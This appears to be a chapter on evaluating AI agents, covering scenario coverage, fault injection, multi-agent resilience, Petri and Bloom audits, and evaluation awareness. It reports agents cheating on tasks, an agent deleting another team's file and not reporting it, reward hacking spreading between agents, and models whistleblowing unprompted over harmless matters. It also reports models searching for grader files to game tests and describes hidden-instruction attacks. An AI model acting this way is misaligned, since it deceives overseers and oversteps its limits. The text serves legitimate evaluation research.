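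In this example, 72 scenarios are also enough. Suppose the error types are numbered 0 to 8 and the tools 0 to 7, with one scenario for each pair. Dividing the sum of the pair's numbers by 4 leaves a remainder that gives the user style, and dividing it by 3 leaves one that gives the persistence setting. For error type 5 in tool 6, the sum is 11, which gives user style 3 and persistence setting 2. Each error type has eight consecutive sums and each tool has nine, so each appears with every user style and every persistence setting. The sums run from 0 to 15, and any twelve consecutive numbers include all twelve combinations of the two remainders, so every user style also appears with every persistence setting.

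This cuts the number of scenarios by 92 percent, but 72 scenarios can include only a quarter of the 288 combinations of error type, tool and user style. If an agent fails only when the flight search returns an old price and the customer is in a hurry, the library may well miss it. Some pairs are also impossible. For example, a tool that only reads data can't falsely confirm a booking. The evaluator has to drop scenarios that contain impossible pairs, then cover in other scenarios any possible pairs that appeared only in the dropped ones.

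### What a full list can miss

Coverage of 100 percent always refers to somebody's list. Deleting an awkward row raises the figure as surely as writing a scenario for it.

A failure mode covered by only one run of one scenario is barely tested. If an agent fails in a particular way in 20 percent of runs, an evaluator needs 14 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing that failure at least once. Even then, 14 runs of the same scenario test only one situation that can lead to the failure. For example, an agent that checks with the user about an unclear refund request might not do so for an unclear train booking.

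A list of failure modes includes only known ones, and Cemri and colleagues say that MAST isn't exhaustive. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, has since described a failure that none of the fourteen modes captures. In experiments with 20,111 agents, those that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it. The share that cheated was 94 percent when the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, and 34 percent when an AI reviewer had rejected it. A library could therefore cover all fourteen modes without including a scenario in which an agent sees another agent cheat.

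A list of failure modes also fits some systems better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different parties and keep their information private. Some of their failures, such as never discovering another agent's useful capability, are missing from MAST. Three of MAST's modes, including repeated steps, don't arise in these systems because they can occur only when agents share one process.

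The size of the "other" category gives a rough idea of how much a list leaves out. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, which a language model sorted into categories. The model labelled 43.1 percent of them "other misalignment". The complaints are unverified, and one complaint can have several labels, so some of these also belong to a named category. Still, an "other" category that large suggests that the named categories need revision.

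One remedy is to derive the modes from recorded runs of the agent. Luo and colleagues had one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempt 24 tasks six times each. A second model, Claude Opus 5, read the 144 records and listed 125 modes, about five per task. Of these, 86 came from outright failures and 20 from attempts that went wrong but recovered. The other 19 came from points that every attempt handled correctly but where a tempting alternative would have failed. For these, the second model had to name the alternative and the check it would have failed. It had to leave out any mode, however plausible, that it couldn't point to in a record. It recorded harness crashes and task defects separately, not as modes.

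The evidence rule keeps guesswork off the list, and the detours and near misses add weak spots that a list of only failures would omit. But the list can only contain what one model did on 24 tasks, so a new model needs new recordings. The evaluator still has to imagine what might go wrong in situations that never came up, such as payments that the old agent couldn't make.

Luo and colleagues also found that a single new scenario shouldn't try to cover every failure mode. In an early trial, every new task that exercised all the modes of its original was the same problem with the surface details changed. They now give full marks to a task that covers 60 percent of the modes, such as three out of five. The five agents they tested as task writers were fairly good at covering the modes, with average coverage scores between 0.70 and 0.97 on the tasks that met the other requirements. The agents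 were much worse at judging difficulty. The target model was supposed to solve each task between one and four times in six, but 75 to 85 percent of the agents' tasks fell outside that range.

### Averages over chosen scenarios

An agent's score depends on which scenarios are chosen, even when every run is graded perfectly. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is its average over 25 scenarios, and the rates for the 20 models range from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the scenarios, in which an agent has to free up space in a shared store of software files. In one run, the agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without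 reporting it.

A gap that wide doesn't depend much on the mix of scenarios. To average 62.8 percent, Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra's average is so low that it can't have cheated in more than about a fifth of the runs of any single scenario.

The mix of scenarios matters more in the middle of the table. Gemini 4 Neon has a rate of 8.0 percent. An agent could get that rate by cheating in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23, or by cheating in 8 percent of the runs of every scenario. A company could avoid the first agent's cheating by keeping it away from two kinds of task, but it would have to monitor the second on every kind. The first agent's rate also depends heavily on which scenarios are included. It would be zero without the two that the agent fails, and with five more like them it would be 7 out of 30, or 23 percent,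 which is worse than Gemini 4 Hydrogen's current 18.6 percent.

None of these figures can be used to predict how often an agent will cheat in a particular company, because that would require weighting each situation by how common it is there. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such cheating is also a bad sign for higher-stakes settings. That may be right, but an average over ordinary tasks doesn't test it. Rates from other evaluators don't settle the question either, because those evaluators use different scenarios and definitions. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts it as cheating when a model leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It treats its own rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private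 so that they stay out of training data, so a company can't check which of the 25 resemble its own work.

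## Injecting errors on purpose

A company that can't inspect another organisation's scenarios can still make its own harder by taking a task that its agent already completes, introducing one error, and running the task again. For example, a search tool might time out or return last week's price.

Most benchmarks don't inject errors. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) points out that SWE-bench, τ-bench and similar tests measure whether an agent completes a task when its tools work. A high score is little evidence of what the agent does when a tool fails. Random samples of real work contain few broken tools, and some errors depend on exact timing or are too dangerous to wait for in a live system, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes.

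When an error is injected, the evaluator also knows where and when it occurred, which is hard to work out afterwards from a trajectory. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected ten types of error into five multi-agent applications, removed every trace of the injection from the records, and asked language models to name the type. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was right 24.8 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. An evaluator who injected the error already knows its type, and can compare the run with a clean run of the same task. Any difference between the two comes from either the error or the model's ordinary variation.

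Injection can't show how often tools break in real use. For that the evaluator still needs logs.

### From processors to Netflix

Hardware engineers had the same trouble with rare failures. By 1990, Jean Arlat and colleagues had published a method for testing dependable systems by injecting faults. Early tools imitated hardware faults by changing the contents of processors and memory. Zhou and colleagues describe later tools that injected faults into networked software. FATE (2011) made a program's reads and writes fail, and Gremlin (2016) disturbed the messages between the small services that make up a web application.

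Hardware testers classify the effects of injected errors in a way that also works for agents. *CHAOS* (2026), a fault injector for simulated processors, distinguishes errors that the system detects but can't recover from, errors that silently corrupt the output, and masked errors, which don't affect the output. For example, a flipped bit in memory is masked if the program never reads it, and a wrong phone number in a record is masked if the agent needs only the address.

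Fault injection resembles mutation testing, in which programmers put bugs into a program to see whether its tests catch them. According to *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of fault injection in cloud software, mutation testing assesses the tests, while fault injection assesses how the system detects, contains and reports a fault. An evaluator of agents can likewise plant an error to test either the agent or the grader.

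Netflix popularized the idea with Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shuts down servers while customers are using them. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (2017) dates its release to July 2012. *Chaos Engineering* (2017) describes the method that grew from this program. Engineers choose a measure of normal service, which at Netflix is the number of videos customers start per second. They predict that a fault will leave it unchanged, then test this by injecting the fault into the live system. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) describes the test as a comparison between a control phase without the fault and an experimental phase with it.

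Agent evaluators have kept this comparison between clean and faulted runs, but they mostly avoid live systems, since a misled agent might cancel a real customer's booking. The right outcome can also differ between the two runs. When a server fails at Netflix, the best result is that no customer notices, but when an agent's payment tool fails, the agent may do best to stop and tell the customer.

### Where an error can enter

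Most evaluators inject errors into tool responses. Software between the agent and its tools alters some responses and passes on the rest unchanged. It can change only the response, so that a search returns an old price while the database holds the new one. It can also change what the tool does. In *BT-Agent* (2026), a set of tests for robot agents, the robot stops short of a button it is trying to press, and for some injected errors the tool reports success even though the action is incomplete. An agent can discover these false reports by looking again, provided the tool it uses to look still works.

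Errors can also enter through the user's request, the agent's instructions or the files it works from. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to make requests vague, for example by changing an instruction to sort by revenue in descending order into one to organise the data appropriately. It also added contradictions, such as a 10 percent discount on orders over $100 that must not exceed $5. Such errors are hard to write, because a sensible programmer might read the $5 as a cap and see no contradiction.

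In a team of agents, the evaluator can inject an error by dropping, delaying, duplicating or altering a message from one agent to another, or by sending it to the wrong recipient. For altered messages, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests either rewriting a correct message from a clean run to fit a failure mode from a list such as MAST, or replaying a bad message from an earlier trial.

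The last place to inject errors is the agent's own record. Jia and colleagues deleted parts of the conversation history to see whether the agent would notice the gap. An evaluator can also add a false step to the history as if the agent had taken it. Fewer tools support such errors. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), for instance, covers tool calls, model calls and messages between agents, and lists memory errors as future work.

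Some testing tools also alter the agent's final answer. Strands Agents' *Chaos Testing*, the manual for one open-source tool, describes options that add invented citations or a confident claim of success. The agent has already finished by then, so these options test whether the user or the next program catches the mistake.

### Type, target, persistence and intensity

Suppose an evaluator wants to inject an error into the airline scenario in which Mia Li cancels her ticket. The evaluator has to specify what goes wrong, on which call, for how long and how badly, because "the cancellation tool fails" is too vague to reproduce.

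The type might be a false confirmation of the cancellation, and the target might be the agent's first call to that tool. The choice of target can decide the result. Zhou and colleagues tested this with teams of agents that look things up in a website's administration pages. When they deleted a tool result in the middle of the search, 74 of 110 runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash still succeeded, because the agents could fetch the table again. When they deleted the message that passed the finished evidence to the next agent, no runs succeeded, because the search was over and the team had no later step at which to repeat it.

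As for persistence, a transient error happens once, an intermittent one comes and goes, and a permanent one affects every call. If a tool fails on 30 percent of calls at random, an agent that tries three times will fail every time with probability

0.3³ = 0.027

or about 3 percent. If the failure is permanent, trying again never helps, and a good agent finds another route or reports the problem. Zhou and colleagues corrupted the evidence that one agent passed to another and gave the team a safeguard that checks the evidence and fetches it again if something is missing. With corruption in the first delivery only, the safeguard raised the number of successes from 0 to 18 out of 18. With corruption in the replacement as well, the number stayed at 0. An evaluator who had tried only one of these settings would have called the safeguard perfect or useless.

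The intensity of injected errors can mean how often they occur or how severe each one is. The Strands Agents manual recommends raising the share of corrupted values in a tool's response from 0 to 100 percent in steps, to see whether performance declines gradually or drops suddenly at some point. It also recommends starting with one broken tool and including a version of every scenario without injected errors.

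A tester who mixes several types of error also has to choose their proportions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses seven types, with timeouts making up 30 percent of the injected errors, server errors 25 percent, rate limits 20 percent and network failures 15 percent. In these four types, which account for 90 percent of the total, the tool openly fails. Another 5 percent are incomplete responses. None of the seven types is a complete, well-formed response with a wrong value, so an agent could do well on this mixture and still accept outdated prices.

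### AgentCheck, step by step

Mazumder and Lia built AgentCheck, released in July 2026, for developers who want to test their own agents. It works with any tools an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A full test has five steps.

1. Run the agent on a task with its real tools. Record every response, together with the tool's name, the values the agent sent and the number of the call. This is the clean run.
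2. Choose one recorded response and one type of error.
3. Run the agent again. When it repeats a recorded call, give it the recorded response, except for the chosen one, which the software alters. If the agent makes a call that isn't in the record, send it to the real tool.
4. Put the two trajectories side by side, find the first difference, and let a program check how the agent handled the error.
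5. Add a possible fix and run the agent a third time with the same error in the same call. The software confirms the fix only if every check that failed in the faulted run now passes.

In one scenario, the agent has to validate the schedule for an automated job. In the clean run, a tool reports that the schedule is valid and the agent passes this on. In the faulted run, the tool times out, but an agent based on Llama 3.3 still reports that the schedule is valid. In the third run, a small program around the tool detects the timeout and repeats the call, and the agent correctly reports the tool's actual result.

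Replaying recorded responses matters because live data changes. If a share price moved between the runs, the developer couldn't tell whether the agent had reacted to the new price or to the error. The clean run still uses the real tools, so Mazumder and Lia advise developers to connect only tools that read data or that run in an isolated copy of the system.

AgentCheck comes with 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve types of error. Mazumder and Lia ran them on five agents built on four models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash used in two different harnesses.

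| Group | Injected error | What the agent should do | Average passes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing tools | Timeout | Report it and invent nothing | 8.6 |
| | Server error | Report it and invent nothing | 9.4 |
| | Permission denied | Report it and not work around it | 8.8 |
| | Renamed or missing field | Notice the mismatch | 10.0 |
| Silent data errors | Outdated value | Warn that it may be out of date | 5.0 |
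| | Two tools that disagree | Report the conflict | 5.2 |
| | Answer to a different question | Notice that it doesn't fit | 4.6 |
| | Empty result | Treat it as missing data, not as "none" | 4.2 |
| Attacks | Hidden instruction in a response | Ignore it | 10.0 |
| | Hidden instruction in a tool's description | Ignore it | 9.2 |
| | Invented fact | Not repeat it | 9.8 |
| | Instruction to send user data elsewhere | Not send it | 7.8 |

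The agent based on DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 105 of the 120 scenarios, and the one based on Llama 3.3 passed 77. The two Gemini agents each passed 96, so the harness made no difference to their total. All five agents did worst on silent data errors, passing 48 percent of those scenarios overall, compared with 92 percent of those with failing tools and 92 percent of those with attacks. Even the DeepSeek agent passed only 29 of the 40 scenarios with silent data errors, which account for 11 of its 15 failures.

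The task in one scenario is to report India's current population. The clean response gives about 1.43 billion for 2024, and the altered one gives 1.21 billion from the 2011 census. The altered response includes the year, so an attentive reader could notice that the figure is out of date. Three agents still presented the census figure as current, and the other two gave the 2024 estimate.

This pattern makes sense, since a timeout message alerts the agent to a problem and an old census figure doesn't. But the size of the gap depends on how Mazumder and Lia wrote their scenarios. They adapted 56 of the 120 from two earlier benchmarks and wrote the rest, including all 40 with silent data errors. The agents might have done even worse if the dates had been less obvious, or better if the data had carried a warning label. Mazumder and Lia say the finding should be treated as a hypothesis.

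#### Which fixes helped

Mazumder and Lia tried several fixes on the Llama agent. Automatically repeating failed calls raised its passes from 3 out of 10 to 10 on timeouts, from 5 to 10 on server errors and from 3 to 10 on permission denials. It did not help with outdated values (4 passes before, 3 after), because a tool with old data returns the same data when called again.

The gains from repeating calls are partly due to the persistence setting. AgentCheck alters only one response, so when the fix repeats the call, the real response comes back. This imitates a brief network problem reasonably well, but a real permission denial rarely goes away on a second try, so the perfect score isn't good evidence that retrying solves permission problems.

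When software checked the fields of each response, passes on empty results rose from 1 to 4, and all the fixes together raised them to 7. No fix raised passes above 7 for contradictory tools or above 4 for irrelevant answers. For outdated values, Mazumder and Lia suggest checking timestamps or giving the agent explicit rules about how recent a source must be, but they tested neither.

Small changes in these scores may be noise. With no fix, the Llama agent passed 8 server-error scenarios in the comparison of the five agents but 5 in the test of fixes. A filter meant to remove hidden instructions apparently raised the server-error score from 5 to 10, although it has no obvious bearing on server errors. Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 scenarios and got identical results, but the difference between the two no-fix scores shows that the whole set isn't that stable. Retrying changed the scores for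 timeouts and permission denials by seven scenarios out of ten, and changes that large are harder to dismiss.

In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) tested a remedy based on the same observation. Their software classifies the failure and then picks a response, such as repeating the call after a timeout or fetching fresh documents to replace outdated ones. They gave each method the same 100 tasks with the same injected errors. With one recovery attempt allowed, their software completed 94.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 85.3 percent for repeating the failed call. However, they chose both the failure categories and the errors, so a new kind of error would be a harder test.

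### Combining errors with repetition and rewording

A tool failure is only one of the things that vary in real use. People phrase the same request differently, and an agent may succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday with identical inputs. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, January 2026) varies all three at once and writes the result as a function:

R(k, ε, λ) = average chance that all k runs of a task succeed, given rewording level ε and error level λ

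Here k is the number of repetitions. At ε = 0.1 the software swaps in synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the conditions. At ε = 0.2 it also paraphrases the request and adds irrelevant details or a correction partway through. The correct final state stays the same. For example, one task is to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a passenger named Bob. The database has one flight at $500 and one at $300, and the run passes only if Bob has a confirmed seat on the $300 flight at the end, however the request is worded.

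The level λ sets how likely each tool call is to fail. Gupta used λ = 0 and λ = 0.2. In the software, λ = 0.2 makes 17.5 percent of calls fail. Some errors are recoverable, such as a rate limit that ends after a short wait, and others aren't, such as a suspended account.

Gupta ran 20 tasks in four domains with two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, for a total of 1,280 runs. Gemini's pass rate was 96.9 percent with the original wording, 88.1 percent with the heavier rewording, and 84.0 percent with rewording and errors together. The heavier rewording alone lowered the pass rate by 8.8 points, compared with 12.9 points for rewording and errors together. That is a larger share than one might expect, since the benchmark was inspired by Chaos Monkey, a tool that deliberately causes failures.

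These figures make it hard to tell how much the errors affected scores. Gupta reports a score of 96.9 percent without errors, but each combination of settings had only 80 runs per model, and no whole number of passes out of 80 gives that percentage. It matches 155 passes out of 160, which suggests it is an average over runs with and without errors.

Many runs at λ = 0.2 also can't have contained an error. A scheduling task takes about two tool calls, and the chance that neither fails is

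0.825² ≈ 0.68

so about two thirds of those runs were clean. For a travel task with five calls the figure is 38 percent. An agent on short tasks can look robust because it seldom meets an error, and a comparison between domains mixes this up with real differences in skill.

Gupta also injected one kind of error at a time and concluded that rate limits do the most harm. The agents passed 75 of 80 runs with rate limits, 78 with incomplete responses, 79 with timeouts and 77 with a mixture. A gap of four runs between the best and the worst is too small to support a ranking. The comparison of harnesses is a little more informative, though the difference could still be due to chance. An agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls recovered from 38 of 47 errors, and one that also critiques its own failures in writing recovered from 35 of 52. Gupta advises that an agent with a benchmark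 score of 90 percent will manage 70 to 80 percent in production, but 20 invented tasks are far from enough to establish this.

The three-way design is still worth keeping, because an evaluator with more tasks could use it to find agents that handle a timeout or an odd phrasing well but fail when both occur together.

### Teams with a faulty member

When several agents work together, one agent's mistake becomes another's input. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, were among the first to measure the effects. They made one agent faulty in each of six existing multi-agent systems, without telling the other agents.

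Two methods were used to inject the errors. AutoTransform rewrites the member's instructions so that it still does its job but adds mistakes that are hard to spot. AutoInject leaves the member unchanged and has a language model alter its messages before they are delivered. By default, it replaces a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message. This gives exact control over the number of errors, which instructions can't guarantee.

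With GPT-3.5 as the underlying model, instructing an agent to make mistakes lowered the average score by 11.4 points, and altering messages lowered it by 12.1. With GPT-4o, altering messages had about the same effect (11.3 points), but instructing an agent to make mistakes lowered the score by 18.2. Huang and colleagues attribute the larger drop to GPT-4o being better at following the instruction to make stealthy mistakes. An evaluator who injects errors by instruction therefore gives stronger models a harder test.

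Systems in which agents pass work down a line lost 23.7 points on average. The loss was 10.5 points when agents talk back and forth, and 5.5 when a higher-level agent compares the others' answers. Programming tasks had the largest loss, 22.6 points, compared with 4.7 for translation. Making more of the messages faulty did more harm than putting more errors into each message. In a few cases the errors helped. One debating system improved by up to 12.1 percent at judging texts, though that task has only 80 items and some of the improvement may be luck.

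Jia and colleagues widened the range of errors to fifteen types, from circular plans to floods of duplicate messages. They measured robustness to each type, f, as

RS_f = tasks completed with error f / tasks completed without errors

so that a system isn't penalised for tasks it couldn't do in the first place. The denominator comes from a single run per task, so it includes some lucky successes that might not have recurred even without an error.

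Systems coped better with an error when their structure gave them a way to catch it. MetaGPT, a programming system in which agents work in a fixed order, kept as little as 44 percent of its successes when a plan contained impossible steps. Table-Critic, in which one agent reviews another's answers about tables and sends back bad ones, kept more than 89 percent. But when Jia and colleagues removed information from a message, MetaGPT kept over 90 percent, because its agents could look up the missing information in a shared store of messages. Camel, a two-agent system without such a store, kept about 67 percent. The systems also did different tasks, so structure may not fully explain these gaps.

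The oddest result came from an error that Jia and colleagues call blind trust. They told Table-Critic's reviewing agent to accept the other agent's work without checking, then put mistakes into that work. With DeepSeek-V3 the system kept 71 percent of its successes, and with the stronger GPT-5 only 6 percent. GPT-5 followed the instruction and stopped checking, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and caught the mistakes. This doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3 is more reliable, because the injected error was itself an instruction, and developers usually want an agent to follow its instructions.

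Zhou and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks. The teams they call flat completed 53.0 percent of tasks despite the injected errors, compared with 3.2 percent for hierarchical teams. This appears to contradict Huang and colleagues, but Zhou and colleagues' flat team is a line of agents with one extra connection, which carries the worker's evidence directly to the agent that makes the final decision. When an error deleted the evidence on the ordinary route, the copy still arrived, and the success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than without the extra connection. When the error occurred before the worker had any evidence to copy, the advantage was less than one point. Labels such as "flat" and "hierarchical" therefore predict little, and an evaluator needs to trace which information reaches which agent by which route.

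The extra connection gave little protection against silent errors. Of the failures that remained in flat teams, 51.6 percent were silent, compared with about 18 percent in the other teams. Across all teams, failures caused by messages with missing content were the most likely to be silent, with 76.2 percent coming without any immediate warning. Strict grading accounts for part of this. One such run failed despite a correct final answer because the supporting evidence was incomplete.

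### Single errors, invented errors and errors that never fire

AgentCheck injects one error at a time, which makes the cause of a failure easier to identify. But real breakdowns often involve several errors at once, since an outage at one company can disable every tool that depends on it. Single-error tests can miss the failures that result. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with corrupted evidence, flat teams succeeded in all 18 runs when one route was corrupted, but in none when every route was corrupted, with or without a safeguard.

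Testing every combination of errors would take too many runs. A reasonable compromise is to test single errors broadly and add the few combinations that share a likely cause, such as failures in a search tool and a booking tool that run on the same server.

Evaluators also invent most injected errors. They decide, for example, that a census will be from 2011 or that a tool will fail on its first call, and an agent's score depends on these choices. Some teams start from recorded problems instead. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) uses public bug reports, which have the same reporting bias as customer complaints.

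A planned error can also fail to occur. If the evaluator plants it in the third call to a tool and the agent makes only two, the run contains no injected error. Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 runs with errors and excluded 318 of them, about 2 percent, because the run ended before the error reached its target. Jia and colleagues had to leave some tasks out of their tool-error tests because the agents used no tools in them.

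Counting runs that never reach the planted error as passes overstates how well the agent handles errors. Suppose 100 runs each have a planted error. The agent never reaches the error in 30 of them and passes them all, and it passes 35 of the other 70. Its pass rate is 65 percent, but it handled the error correctly in only half of the runs that reached it.

Zhang and colleagues guard against this by comparing every faulted run with its clean partner and checking for the error's expected effect. A planted loop must produce at least three identical calls, and an oversized response must be more than 1.3 times as long as the original. When the effect was missing, they repaired the injection rather than discarding the run. The check works less well for delays. A 15-second delay in a tool had a median measured value of 15.0 seconds, but the same delay in a message between agents changed the measured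 time by −3 to +26 seconds, because the receiving agent's working time varies so much.

Leaving out runs in which the agent never encountered the injected error can also introduce bias. For example, a careful agent rereads a reservation after cancelling it and encounters an error injected into that second read. A careless agent misses the error because it never rereads the reservation. If the evaluator drops the careless agent's runs, the two agents can end up with similar scores, so the results should state how many runs each agent finished without encountering the error.

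## Letting another model write the scenarios

A tester who followed a run live could plant an error wherever the agent went next, so that every agent would encounter it. People can do this for a handful of runs but not for thousands, so evaluators have begun to use another language model instead. That model invents the situation, simulates the customer and the tools, and changes its plan during the run.

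ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues published in 2023, is an early form of the idea. It uses a language model in place of working tools, which are the most laborious part of a scenario to build. The model reads the description of a tool and the agent's call, then writes a plausible response. τ-bench, by contrast, needed thirteen functions and a full database before any agent could book a flight. With ToolEmu, an evaluator can test an agent that makes bank transfers without building a banking system. In a second mode, the same model tries to write responses that are likely to lead the agent into a dangerous mistake.

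### How Petri runs an audit

Petri, short for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, leaves even more to the second model. Anthropic released it as open-source software in October 2025. It tests how models behave when they can deceive or flatter a user, resist a shutdown, or cheat on a task. A test run, called an audit, has six steps.

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, usually a paragraph in ordinary language. One seed might put the agent in a fictional company, have it summarise documents for tomorrow's meeting, and bury evidence of wrongdoing deep in the files.
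2. A language model called the auditor plans the audit. It writes the instructions for the target, which is the model under test, and defines the target's tools.
3. The auditor sends the first request in the role of the user. When the target calls a tool, the auditor writes the result. The company's files and emails exist only as text that the auditor makes up when the target asks for them.
4. If an approach leads nowhere, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another.
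5. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the manual for the current version, lists 38 built-in dimensions, such as flattery that nobody asked for. The judge gives each a score from 1 to 10 and a written reason that cites particular messages.
6. The researcher reads the most worrying transcripts and revises the seed.

Anthropic says testing a new hypothesis this way takes only minutes of hands-on work. A full set of audits on one model takes a few hours, and each conversation can run up to 30 turns by default.

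This speed makes it easier to run controlled comparisons, including ones that a team building every variant by hand would probably skip. In the first large round of audits, which covered 14 models, several tried to disclose the company's wrongdoing without being told to. Anthropic then varied the scenario one element at a time. Removing the target's permission to act independently usually made the most difference. GPT-5's average whistleblowing score, for example, fell from about 0.25 to below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores also fell when the company's leaders weren't complicit and when the wrongdoing was harmless, but some models still tried to expose a company for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy.

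A tester that adapts also makes the results harder to compare. Two targets with the same seed have different conversations, because the auditor reacts to what each one does, so some of the gap between their scores is the auditor's doing. Rollback complicates the scores further. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10 percent of conversations, and the evaluator keeps the worst of eight branches. If the branches are independent, the chance of finding misbehaviour is

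1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 0.57

That is a good way to find out what an agent might do, but the 57 percent figure doesn't measure how often the agent does it. Because the tools are invented, there is also no final database for a program to check. A model has to grade the transcript instead, and model judges make mistakes.

### Petri for breadth, Bloom for depth

Petri tries many situations a few times each. Anthropic has combined it with a second tool, Bloom, which examines one chosen behaviour in depth. Bloom generates a suite of scenarios for that behaviour and runs them with Petri's auditor and target. Meridian Labs recommends Bloom to researchers who want to measure a single behaviour reproducibly.

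One of Petri's built-in seeds tests whether the target is sycophantic toward a user in a manic episode. If the target flatters this user, the evaluator learns that this can happen, but not how often. Bloom could generate many such users, with different plans and different ways of describing them, and estimate the rate. That estimate would hold for Bloom's invented users, and evaluators would have to check usage logs to see whether real users resemble them.

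Petri's collection has grown from 111 seeds at its launch to 181 in the version that Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes. The 70 new seeds include scenarios with agents that could collude, conflicts between professional duties and ethics, and private information that could clear someone of blame. In another, the target can call on a model that has no safety training.

The seeds start as a long list of ideas, some from real incidents and safety research, and many deliberately far-fetched. The developers turn the promising ideas into rough drafts and drop any that duplicate another seed, don't measure anything clear, or seem unlikely to produce informative results. They run the remaining drafts on a few models, read the transcripts, and rewrite any seeds the auditor misunderstood.

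Anthropic suggests including an older model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in these trials, because it misbehaves more readily and can show that a seed is capable of provoking the behaviour. This is sensible, but it may favour temptations that work on older models. Evaluators could discard a seed as ineffective when a more capable model would have exploited it.

The mix of seeds in this collection isn't designed to match how often situations occur in the real world. Anthropic warns that absolute scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly provoke a behaviour, and calls that frequency "largely arbitrary". Adding more seeds that encourage deception would raise a model's average deception score even if the model stayed the same, just as extra scenarios would change Gray Swan's averages. Comparisons between models are more reliable, but they can still be misleading if two models deceive in response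 to different kinds of seed and the new seeds include more of one kind than the other.

In version 2.0, two auditor models each ran all 181 seeds on every target, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judges scored each transcript, so each target received 1,086 scores, but these scores come from only 181 situations.

### How a model recognises a test

All this assumes that the target behaves in an invented company as it would in a real one. But it has become common for models to recognize that someone is testing them, which is called evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports rates of 1 to 2 percent in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6 percent in some later experimental models. During a test, some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what would satisfy the grader.

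Following earlier work by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, Anthropic distinguishes two sources of suspicion. Environment-driven cues come from careless simulation, such as a user who behaves implausibly, tool responses that contradict each other, or a temptation so convenient that it seems planted. Task-driven cues come from the situation the evaluator wants to test. An agent with unusual authority, conflicting goals and access to secrets has some reason to suspect a test even when the auditor writes the emails well.

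An evaluator can correct a contradictory tool response without changing what the scenario measures. But a test of whether an agent abuses unusual authority has to give the agent that authority, so some task-driven cues have to stay.

Injected errors can also make a model suspect a test. Models sometimes mention this possibility when a tool fails or a file has changed since they last read it. They seem to do this in real use too, so such a remark doesn't prove that the simulation was poor. If an evaluator plants text in an agent's own earlier steps, the model may also recognise that it didn't write that text.

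For version 2.0, Anthropic tried two remedies for environment-driven cues. It added a realism classifier, a language model that checks each message from the auditor before the target sees it and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. It also rewrote the seeds by hand, adding specific names, places and background so that the auditor had less to make up. In the same rewrite, it removed statements that nobody was supervising the agent and moved the opportunities to misbehave to later, less obvious points in the conversation.

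On Claude models, the rewritten seeds alone reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7 percent, the classifier alone by 37.2 percent, and the two together by 47.3 percent. These are relative drops, so a model that mentioned the test in 40 percent of conversations would still mention it in about 21 percent. If the two remedies worked independently, the combined drop would be about 51 percent (1 − 0.783 × 0.628). The measured drop is close to that, so they seem to remove mostly different cues.

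But the developers measured awareness by what models wrote in their reasoning. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic has no firm evidence of how much the remedies reduced this unstated awareness.

The remedies also had a drawback. Several models took less initiative in the more realistic audits. When the developers read the transcripts, they found that the temptations now came later and were surrounded by mundane material, and that some models had missed or ignored them. Less initiative therefore doesn't necessarily mean better behaviour, since an agent that never notices a temptation hasn't shown that it would resist it. The evaluator needs to record whether each agent came across the temptation, just as with injected errors.

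### Borrowing from real software

Another way to make a simulation more convincing is to replace some of its invented material with real material. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor a store of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to use when it set up tests of coding agents.

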